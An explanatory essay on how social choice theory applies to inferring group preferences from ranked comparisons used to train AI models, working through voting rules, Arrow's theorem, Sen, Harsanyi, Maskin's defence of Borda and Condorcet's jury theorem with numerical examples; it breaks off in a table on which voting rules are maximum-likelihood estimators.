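# Inferring a group's preferences from ranked votes, for agents that learn values

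## What does it mean to learn a group's values from votes?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. It goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who disagreed about how to count ranked ballots. The subject developed around elections, committees and economic policy. It is now relevant to AI too, because a chatbot needs a default way of behaving for millions of users who want different things, and its developer learns what they want mostly by asking which of several answers they prefer.

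For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, and had them rank four candidate answers to each prompt. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and made some changes to it as a result. Participants agreed with a model applying the Spec about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with it were concentrated in areas such as political content and sexual or graphic material. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone on some of the questions that divided participants.

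Each of those rankings is an *ordinal preference*, which records that a person prefers one answer to another but not by how much. The smallest piece of a ranking is a *pairwise comparison*, one person's choice of which of two options they prefer. A ranking of four answers contains six of these. *Cardinal utility* also includes strength of preference. It gives each option a number, and the difference between two numbers shows how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. Someone with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for three answers loses little if they get the second instead of the first, but a lot if they get the third.

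Adding utilities up across people also requires *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person gains more from an option than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (Ann is better off under this policy than Ben is) from comparisons of units (Ann gains twice as much from the switch as Ben loses). Kenneth Arrow, the economist who set up the modern framework in 1951, held that interpersonal comparisons have no meaning. Amartya Sen thought that ranking whole states of society may require them. Anyone who accepts comparisons of units can use *average utility*, also called utilitarian welfare, which is the mean of everyone's cardinal utility for an option.

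### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers usually train models on comparisons using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a *reward model*, a learned function that scores each possible output, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of choosing one answer over the other. Further training then adjusts the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing outputs or actions (possibly at random), so that its outputs score highly without the policy drifting too far from the original model.

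The reward model gives each answer one score, however many people supplied the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators really disagree, fitting that score is preference aggregation, not just estimation. The pipeline therefore contains a voting rule, even if nobody chose one, so it helps to know what the simple voting rules do.

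### One set of ballots, counted several ways

Suppose 100 people rank three answers, A, B and C, from best to worst. Fifty-five people rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

*Plurality* counts first places only. A has 55, B has 45, C has none, and A wins.

In a *majority comparison* of two options, the one that more voters rank higher wins, regardless of how they rank the other options. Suppose A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. A is then the *Condorcet winner*, because it beats every other option. *Copeland's rule* ranks all the options by their wins and losses, so A comes first with two wins, B second with one win and one loss, and C last with two losses.

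The *Borda count* gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145, and C gets 45. So B wins, even though a majority prefers A to B.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 55 | 45 | 0 | A |
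| Copeland (majority contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda (points) | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, also gives a second way to compute an option's Borda score, which is to add up the votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. B has 45 votes against A and 100 against C, which again makes 145. A learning system can therefore compute Borda from the totals for each pair alone. These totals are also enough for Copeland, but not for plurality. For example, two voters with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A produce a tie in every pair, and so do two voters with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B. But the first two voters put A and C on top, while the other two put B and C on top.

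The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* says the debate over whether A or B should win is still open. Condorcet's side argues that A is stable, because a majority would vote to keep A against any rival. Borda's side argues that margins should count as well as victories. A wins its two contests by ten votes each, while B wins one unanimously and narrowly loses the other. For Borda's side, it also matters that 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

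A supporter of A can fairly reply that B's lead depends entirely on C. None of the 100 voters prefers C to B, yet without C on the ballot, even the Borda count gives A the win by 55 to 45. Borda's defenders can answer that C's position is evidence, because the 45 voters who prefer B rank A below even C, presumably because they dislike A quite a lot.

Awarding 2, 1 and 0 points means assuming that every voter values their middle option exactly halfway between their best and their worst, and that the gap in value between best and worst is the same for every voter. The ballots provide no evidence for either assumption.

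The choice of rule can easily look like routine data processing. In *CoVal*, a follow-up to OpenAI's exercise, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had 982 people rank three answers per prompt. They needed one crowd ordering for each prompt to test their method against, so they averaged each answer's position across the people who had ranked it, which is a Borda count on a different scale. In the running example, the average positions are 1.9 for A, 1.55 for B and 2.55 for C, so B ranks first again.

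### Two populations behind the same ballots

Now give the 100 voters utilities. Here is a population that would cast exactly the ballots above:

| First population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 55 | 94.5 | 13.5 |

And here is another:

| Second population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the 45 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
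| Total | 55 | 14.5 | 4.5 |

In the first population, the 55 voters prefer A only slightly, while the 45 strongly prefer B. Choosing A over B raises the majority's total utility by 55 × 0.1 = 5.5 and lowers the minority's by 45, so B has the higher average utility, 0.945 to 0.55. In the second population, the same choice raises the majority's total by 49.5 and lowers the minority's by 9, so A has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.145. An agent that sees only the ballots cannot tell which population cast them.

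In the second table, the 45 voters' values never exceed 0.2, while everyone else's run up to 1. This difference in scale accounts for part of the effect. But if we rescale the values so that each person's best option is worth 1 and their worst 0, the 45 have B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B's total rises to 50.5, still behind A's 55. So the ballots lack both a common scale between people and the spacing between the options on each person's own scale. Choosing a common scale leaves the spacing unknown, and the spacing alone can change the winner.

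The first population illustrates an old complaint about majority rule, that a lukewarm majority can override a minority with a great deal to lose. With two options and equal stakes, majority rule maximises total utility. When stakes differ, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, total utility is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, meaning how much more utility they get from the option they prefer than from the other. Between A and B in the first population, the weights are 0.1 for each of the 55 and 1 for each of the 45, so the weighted vote is 5.5 to 45 instead of 55 to 45.

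The participants in OpenAI's original study did supply something closer to stakes. Hitzig and colleagues explain that, besides ranking answers, participants rated criteria that an answer might meet on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether they wanted the criterion met or avoided, and the size showed how much they cared. But they rated criteria, not whole answers, and someone who rates a criterion 10 may well care no more about it than someone else who rates it 6.

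### Mistakes and real conflicts

So far the ballots have counted as reports of what people want. They can also be reports of what people think is true.

Suppose the 100 voters are doctors, and A, B and C are treatments, one of which works best. Which one that is doesn't depend on anyone's vote. Some of the doctors are wrong, and the agent has to infer the best treatment from their imperfect testimony. How strongly the doctors feel has no direct bearing on which treatment works best. If they are reasonably competent and make their mistakes independently, more votes bring the agent closer to the truth.

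Suppose instead that the voters are neighbours and A, B and C are uses for a piece of land. The 45 who put A last may be right about their own interests. Polling another thousand neighbours would measure the split more exactly but not resolve it. The strength of people's preferences also matters a good deal here.

Standard RLHF takes the first view. It treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth, an approach that Halpern and colleagues describe as successful on tasks where evaluators largely agree. There is decent evidence that it doesn't fit every task. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing of AI for mental health, cites a dataset called DICES in which demographic factors predicted who would disagree about whether an answer was safe. Independent random errors would not correlate with demographics,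 but a bias shared by one group would, so the pattern doesn't rule out every kind of error. *Expert Evaluation* itself documents disagreement among experts that is harder to attribute to mistakes of any kind, because it follows from the different professional frameworks and norms they apply.

Some disagreements fit neither description. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity among the sources of disagreement. Two people who share all the relevant values can rank the answers in opposite orders because they read the prompt differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds annotators who have no settled preference but mark one of the answers anyway. A sincere choice can also mislead. The Stanford chapter imagines a smart pantry whose owner takes the Doritos out of habit whenever they are offered, but would rather eat something healthier.

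All of these people produce the same data, a mark beside one of two options. Whoever builds the agent has to decide how to interpret that mark, based partly on considerations outside the dataset.

### Three targets

Imagine an agent that has somehow learned every number in the two utility tables. It still needs to know what to aim for.

It could aim for *majority support* and choose the option that most people prefer to each alternative, which is A in both populations. This procedure is attractive because everyone's vote counts equally and nobody has to judge whose feelings are stronger.

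It could maximise *average utility*, which means choosing B in the first population and A in the second. This method fully counts how strongly people prefer one option to another, so a large enough gain to some people can justify any loss to others.

Or it could look for a *fair spread of utility*. The simplest rule of this kind, maximin, ranks options by how well the worst-off person does. In both populations, A leaves 45 people at 0. B leaves nobody below 0.9 in the first and nobody below 0.1 in the second, so maximin chooses B both times.

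| Target | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support | A | A |
| Average utility | B | A |
| Position of the worst off | B | B |

The utilitarian and the egalitarian disagree about the second population. Choosing B there takes nine-tenths of the available benefit from 55 people to raise the other 45 from 0 to 0.2. A utilitarian will object that the loss is far larger than the gain. An egalitarian will answer that those 45 get nothing under A, and that the majority's gains don't make up for that.

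Prioritarians take one of the positions in between. They add up utilities as utilitarians do, but give extra weight to gains by people who have little. One way to do this is to raise each person's utility to some power *r* between 0 and 1 before summing. At *r* = 1 this is the ordinary total. In the second population, A wins when *r* is above roughly 0.3 and B wins when it is below, so people who agree on the general form of the rule can still disagree about the choice.

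Halpern and colleagues give an example in which two answers have the same average utility. The first gives everybody a utility of 2, and the second gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them as utilitarian welfare does, ranks the first answer higher. With two people, the first scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 3 × 1 = 3.

The targets also differ in what an agent must know to pursue them. To maximize average utility, an agent must compare gains and losses between people. For maximin, it must compare how well off people are to identify who is worst off, but it doesn't need to know the size of the gaps. Majority support requires neither comparison, which is a large part of its appeal for an agent that has only ballots.

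## What can be decided from rankings alone?

Rankings are enough to decide between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that gaining a vote never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favor (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Adding a third option can make this fail. Suppose 40 people rank three options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B.

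| Contest | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| B over C | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| C over A | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever option an agent picks, at least 60 of the 100 people prefer one particular alternative. Condorcet discovered such cycles.

Some sets of preferences rule out majority cycles. For example, if the options are tax rates and everyone likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, then the median voter's favourite beats every other rate in a majority vote. But an agent can't count on people's preferences having this structure. When A, B and C form a cycle, it could draw lots among them, which a later section covers, or look for a better rule.

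### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in general terms what a better rule could look like. Write x ≽ᵢ y if person *i* ranks x at least as high as y, and x ≻ᵢ y if they rank it strictly higher. Without the subscript, the symbols stand for the group's ranking. A *profile* is the full list of everyone's rankings, and a rule F turns each profile into a group ranking. Arrow set five conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
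|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever rankings people submit | F is defined for every profile (≽₁, …, ≽ₙ) |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | If x ≻ᵢ y for all *i*, then x ≻ y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | If each person orders x and y the same way in two profiles, so does the group |
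| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no *i* such that x ≻ᵢ y implies x ≻ y for all x and y in every profile |

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority comparison fails only the ordering condition, and the Borda count fails only independence. For example, in the previous section, 55 people ranked A, B, C and 45 ranked B, C, A, so B won the Borda count by 145 points to 110. If the 45 switch to ranking B, A, C, then A's score rises to 155 and A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

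*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short proof that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) provides a computer-checked version.

1. Suppose every voter ranks B either first or last. Then the group must also rank B first or last. Otherwise there would be options A and C with A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Let every voter now move C above A. Because B sits at one end of every ballot, nobody has to move A or C past B, so by independence the group still has A ≽ B and B ≽ C, and therefore A ≽ C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so by the Pareto condition C ≻ A, a contradiction.

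2. Start again with B last on every ballot, so that the group ranks it last. Let the voters move B from last place to first, one after another. By the end the group ranks B first, so there must be a first voter, V, whose move lifts B off the bottom. By step 1, B jumps straight to the top.

3. Now let V rank A above B above C. Everyone who moved before V keeps B first, everyone after V keeps B last, and all of them order A and C however they like. Between A and B, each ballot matches the ones just before V's move, when the group had B last, so A ≻ B. Between B and C, each ballot matches the ones just after V's move, when the group had B first, so B ≻ C. Hence A ≻ C. By independence, where people put B has no bearing on the order of A and C, so the group prefers A to C whenever V does. The same goes for every pair that doesn't include B.

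4. Repeat the argument with C in B's role, and some voter must dictate the order of A and B. But V's move in step 2 changed the group's order of A and B while everyone else's ballot stayed the same, so that voter can only be V. The other pairs that include B work the same way, and V is a dictator.

Each time the proof moves from one set of ballots to another, it relies on independence to infer that the group's ranking of two options stays the same, as long as no voter has changed how they rank those two.

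### Too little information

Amartya Sen attributes the theorem to a shortage of information. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), he traces this shortage to the 1930s, when economists stopped comparing one person's gains with another's. Lionel Robbins had persuaded them that such comparisons had no scientific basis, since "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". That left economists with only each person's ranking, which is about as much information as a voting official has.

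Sen illustrates the problem with the division of a cake. Suppose three people share a cake, and each votes for whichever division gives them a bigger slice. Any two of them can vote to take some from the third. The votes are the same whether the third person has most of the cake or hardly any, so a rule based only on votes can't treat the two cases differently. Sen points out that Arrow's conditions together also prevent the rule from using the sizes of the slices as facts about the options, because they force it to ignore what the options are and depend only on who prefers which.

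Sen's remedy was to let a rule use utility numbers uᵢ(x) and to state which information in them is meaningful. Some differences between two sets of numbers mean nothing, like the difference between a length in centimetres and the same length in inches. Each assumption about what is meaningful therefore specifies which changes of scale must not affect the group's ranking. The table shows which rules remain if Arrow's other conditions hold. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

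| What the numbers measure | Changes that must make no difference | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable between people | uᵢ → φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate increasing function for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Cardinal, not comparable | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | uᵢ → φ(uᵢ), with the same increasing function for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
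| Cardinal, comparable units | uᵢ → auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone | Average utility |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | uᵢ → auᵢ + b, with the same a > 0 and b for everyone | Average utility, maximin, leximin |
| Fully comparable, with a meaningful zero | uᵢ → auᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone | All of these and prioritarian rules |

The second population from the previous section shows why ranking options by average utility requires a unit shared across people. In that population, 55 people value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while 45 value A at 0 and B at 0.2. A has the higher total utility, 55 to 14.5. If we multiply the utilities of the 45 by ten, B's total becomes 95.5 and the ranking flips. Without a shared unit, that multiplication only relabels the same preferences, so it must not change the ranking.

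If we instead add 5 to every utility of the 45, both totals rise by 225 and average utility still favours A. The worst-off people under either option are now the 55, who have 1 under A and 0.1 under B, so maximin switches from B to A. Maximin therefore needs utility levels that can be compared between people. With the original utilities, a prioritarian who raises each utility to the power 0.2 before summing prefers B by 67.3 to 55. If we add 1 to everybody's utility, the same prioritarian prefers A by 108.2 to 102.7, so prioritarian rules of this form also need a meaningful zero.

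Full comparability leaves little room for compromise. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set out a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers for groups of three or more. Suppose a rule treats people alike, counts a gain to anyone as an improvement if nobody loses, ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, and doesn't always side with the better-off when two people's interests conflict. If it also respects the changes of scale in the fifth row, it must either be leximin or follow total utility whenever the totals differ. Also requiring that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking leaves only the utilitarian rule. If only levels are comparable, as in the third row, the rule must be leximin.

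### Why cardinal numbers alone don't help

Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility still holds for the cardinal utilities in the second row of the table. This is surprising because cardinal utilities contain the strength of each person's preferences, which seems to be what the ballots lacked.

Blackorby and Bossert explain this with school algebra. Under independence, the group's order of A and B can depend only on each person's utilities for A and B. Suppose someone has utility 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Non-comparability allows us to multiply both numbers by 10 and subtract 9, which gives 1 and 0. The rule has to treat this large preference the same as the original slight one. In general, if v > u and an increasing function φ sends them to φ(v) and φ(u), then multiplying by a = (φ(v) − φ(u)) / (v − u) and adding b = φ(u) − au gives the same two values. So the rule can use only the order of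 each person's two utilities.

The gap between utilities of 1 and 0.9 is small only in comparison with something else. Non-comparability rules out comparing it with another person's gap, and independence rules out comparing it with the same person's utility for a third option. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because it violates independence. Each person's scale then depends on their best and worst options, so a change in how someone feels about C can reverse the group's order of A and B.

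One way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to add one of the two measures that rankings lack. Sen adds comparisons between people. Another way is to relax the independence condition.

### Harsanyi's argument from risk

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive utilitarianism from people's attitudes to risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s how to get cardinal utilities from choices between lotteries. Their method can assign a utility of 1 to a person's best option and 0 to their worst. If the person is indifferent between getting option B for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best option and a 10% chance of the worst, then B's utility is 0.9.

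Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what economists now call the aggregation theorem. In the version that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, discusses, it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so that they rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of some utility function uᵢ.
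2. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it strictly better, so does the group.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the group's ranking:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b, with every aᵢ > 0.

Roughly, the third premise makes the group's preferences depend only on each person's expected utility. Under the first two, each person's expected utility and the group's are both linear in the probabilities of outcomes, so the group's must be a weighted sum of the individuals'.

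This doesn't contradict Arrow, because Harsanyi's theorem applies to one population with fixed utilities and has no condition linking that population to any other. The theorem also leaves the weights open. Each person's utilities come from their own choices, so their scale is arbitrary, and the weights have to supply the missing comparison between people. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. *A welfarist version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) gets a symmetric formula by adding a condition that people's identities don't matter, but swapping two people's numbers is a fair test only if the numbers are already on a common scale.

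Sen's main objection is that the utilities describe how someone chooses under risk, which may not be how well off they are. A person who values B at 0.9 by the lottery method may like B almost as much as their favourite, or they may hate gambling. If well-being is some curved function of the lottery number, a sum of lottery numbers isn't a sum of well-being, and the theorem could equally well support prioritarianism.

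Harsanyi replied that if we agree to choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare is mere camouflage. Greaves offers a better defence. Before decision theory, people who talked about "well-being" had no settled way to say that one improvement was twice as large as another, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. On that view, the lottery method was a legitimate way of making a vague word precise, and the dispute is largely about words.

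Other replies have been more technical. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many populations at once, as Sen's framework does, and argued that at least one of Sen's major objections had been answered. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse appealed to the theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that they had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he didn't think it rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

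Greaves's defence seems right about the word, but someone building an agent still has to decide whether a cautious person's reluctance to gamble should count in a choice that involves no gambling. The premises are also open to dispute. Two patients might have an equal need for the last dose of a medicine. Someone who would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either patient rejects the second premise, because expected utility theory ranks the coin toss no higher than the two outcomes it might produce.

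### Ratings need a shared scale

It may be easier to ask people for grades. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose giving each option its median grade and choosing the option with the highest median. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so the method satisfies a form of independence. It also ranks the options without cycles and has no dictator.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because grades are not rankings. But suppose three people grade two answers out of 10:

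| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Cal | 5 | 8 |
| Median | 5 | 6 |

Y wins. Now suppose Ben marks more harshly and gives X a 1 and Y a 2. He still prefers Y, and his opinion of the answers may be unchanged. But Y's median falls to 3 while X's stays at 5, so X wins.

If a 6 means the same thing from everyone, this result is right, because Ben has reported that both answers are worse. If Ben just uses the numbers differently, the result reflects only his grading style. To prevent that, the result would have to stay the same when each person's grades are transformed by a separate increasing function. This is the first row of Sen's table, where Arrow's impossibility applies again. So grades avoid the impossibility only because a common scale allows comparisons between people. How far people share such a scale is an empirical question for later.

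### In defence of rankings

There is still a serious case for using only rankings. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them both and seeing which they take. The only comparable test of how *strongly* they prefer x uses lotteries, which bring in attitudes to risk. Maskin agrees with Harsanyi's critics that these attitudes differ from strength of preference and have doubtful moral relevance when the choice involves no risk. Asking people how strongly they prefer an option also gives them a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options.

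Sen answers that comparisons don't have to be exact to be useful. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't measure either. In the first population of the previous section, moving from A to B cost each of 55 people 0.1 and gave each of 45 people 1. B still has the higher total utility even if a unit for the minority is worth only an eighth of a unit for the majority. A rough idea of how the two groups' units compare is therefore enough in this case, though it wouldn't be in a closer one.

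Sen's side faces a harder problem in deciding what to compare. Sen warns that people who have long been deprived may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Equating everyone's best option has the opposite flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that it treats someone content with cheap food as equal to someone satisfied only by caviar. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be. Such comparisons are more defensible, but they are further from anything an agent could learn from votes.

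So the observability argument is a serious objection to particular measures of intensity, but it doesn't show that intensity is meaningless or irrelevant. A ranking-only rule still trades off some people's preferences against others', without using any information about how much anyone cares.

### Does independence ask too much?

Maskin accepts rankings as the input and challenges Arrow's independence condition instead. The usual reason for the condition is that it rules out spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins on first-place votes even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

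It also rules out some more useful evidence. Maskin's other example has the same ballots as the previous section, where Borda's supporters argued that the 45 strongly prefer B to A because they ranked C between them. If those voters move C to the bottom, that evidence disappears.

An observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the three options in advance should expect a wider gap between a voter's utilities for B and A when the voter ranks C between them. The voter has a high, a middle and a low utility. If C is in the middle, the gap between B and A runs from high to low, whereas if C is first or last, it covers only part of that distance. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the group's order of x and y may depend only on how each person orders them and how many options each person places between them. This still rules out the Rubio problem, because Rubio's supporters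 never put Rubio between Kasich and Trump.

Under this weaker condition, the impossibility no longer holds. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it along with universal domain, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options, a positive response to added support, continuity, and a mild consistency condition on merging groups that already agree on a ranking. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a new axiom.

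The cycle at the start of this section illustrates the argument. Suppose equal thirds of the voters hold the three rankings. If A beat B, then by symmetry B would have to beat C and C would have to beat A, which no ranking allows, so all three tie, even though two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B. Among these three rankings, everyone who prefers A to B puts the two next to each other, and everyone who prefers B to A puts C in between. Whether A finishes above B therefore depends only on the share of voters who prefer A to B, and that share must be more than two-thirds. In the original example it is 65%, and B finishes first with 110 Borda points to A's 105 and C's 85.

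The Borda count ranks B above A even though 65 of the 100 people prefer A to B, because it in effect counts each of the other 35 twice. Maskin acknowledges that this is an interpersonal comparison, in which one person's two-place preference cancels two people's one-place preferences, even though none of the axioms mentions comparing people.

The inference also depends on the observer knowing nothing about the options, but an agent often knows something about them. In the example with 55 and 45 ballots, all 100 voters prefer B to C, as they would if C were a copy of B with a typo. The 45 voters who rank B, C, A would then have revealed nothing about how much they dislike A, but the Borda count would still give B the extra points. Whoever lists the options could therefore change the result by adding near-copies. Maskin answers that society should choose its rule before it knows the options.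 This is reasonable for a constitution, but less so for a developer whose own model writes the candidate answers.

Relaxing independence does not have to lead to Borda. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies other rules that meet Maskin's weaker condition, and Maskin credits Gendler with one that fails only the consistency condition on merging groups. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently and, with five other axioms, arrive at Split Cycle, a majority-based method that disregards the narrowest victory in each cycle. In the example with 40, 35 and 25 voters, the narrowest victory is C's 20-vote win over A. Disregarding it leaves A undefeated, so Split Cycle chooses A, while Borda chooses B.

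## When can votes be treated as noisy reports of one answer?

In the example with a majority cycle, Borda chose B and Split Cycle chose A. Condorcet would have asked which choice is more likely to be right. *Condorcet's theory of voting* (Young, 1990) explains that he believed one choice is objectively best for society, another second best, and so on, and that voters sometimes misjudge this order. On that view, votes are evidence about the correct order, and combining them is a statistical problem.

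### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each of *n* voters picks the correct one with the same probability *p* > 1/2, and their errors are independent. Then the probability that a majority is correct rises with *n* (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For odd *n* it equals

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

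where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

If 101 voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, then on average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9. A majority needs 51, about two standard deviations below the average, so the probability that the majority is right is about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes gets closer to 60%, so it almost never falls below half.

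When each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, it takes many voters to make the majority reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each voter is right with probability *p* = 0.6, the majority is right more than 80% of the time once there are at least 17 voters. This takes 71 voters if *p* = 0.55 and 7,083 if *p* = 0.505. If *p* is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At *p* = 0.4, the majority of a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

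List and Goodin showed in 2001 that, with more than two options, plurality voting converges on the correct one even if each voter is right less than half the time, as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one. With five options, a 24% chance of picking the correct one and a 19% chance of picking each of the others is enough.

### How Young derived the Kemeny rule

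To estimate a whole ranking, Condorcet assumed that a true ranking exists and that each voter judges each pair correctly with probability *p* > 1/2, independently of their other judgments and of other voters. His instructions for handling cycles were obscure. Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, try two natural readings of them on an example with four options. One reading leaves two options unranked, and the other overrules a majority for no reason.

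Young's solution was to choose the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the earlier cycle, 65 of 100 people put A above B, 75 put B above C, and 60 put C above A.

1. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C. Then 65 people judged A against B correctly and 35 did not, which has probability C(100, 65) p⁶⁵ (1 − p)³⁵.
2. On the same supposition, 75 people were right about B and C, but only 40 were right about A and C. Independence lets us multiply the three probabilities, which gives C(100, 65) C(100, 75) C(100, 40) p¹⁸⁰ (1 − p)¹²⁰.
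3. Do the same for the other five rankings. Since C(100, 65) = C(100, 35), the counting factors never change. Only p^agree (1 − p)^disagree differs, where "agree" is the number of individual judgments that match the supposed ranking.
4. Because *p* > 1/2, more agreement means a higher likelihood. A, B, C matches 180 judgments, B, C, A matches 170, and no other ranking matches more than 150.

So A, B, C is the best estimate, whatever the value of *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the votes are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as probable under A, B, C as under B, C, A. Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments is called the *Kemeny rule*, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959.

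Condorcet's model allows a voter to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The *Mallows model* excludes such cycles. It makes the probability of a ballot proportional to φᵈ, where *d* is the number of pairs on which the ballot differs from the true ranking and φ lies between 0 and 1. The Kemeny rule again gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking. Computing this estimate is NP-hard, although Singh and de Raaij note that standard optimisation software can often find it in practice.

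The most likely ranking need not start with the option most likely to be best. Suppose all six rankings were equally plausible before the vote, and write *r* for *p*/(1 − *p*). The probability that A is best is then proportional to *r*¹⁸⁰ + *r*¹³⁰, the sum over the two rankings that put A first. For B, the sum is *r*¹⁷⁰ + *r*¹⁵⁰. A is ahead if *p* is above roughly 0.505, and B is ahead if it is lower. B is also the Borda winner, and when *p* is barely above half, these sums always order the options by their Borda scores.

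### Which rules are estimates of a truth?

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started from existing voting rules and looked for models of voters' errors that would justify them. They required votes to be independent given the true answer and to follow the same distribution for every voter.

| Rule | Can estimate the best option? | Can estimate the full ranking? |
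|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | No | Yes |
| Bucklin (count first places, then top-two places and so on, until an option has a majority) | No | No |
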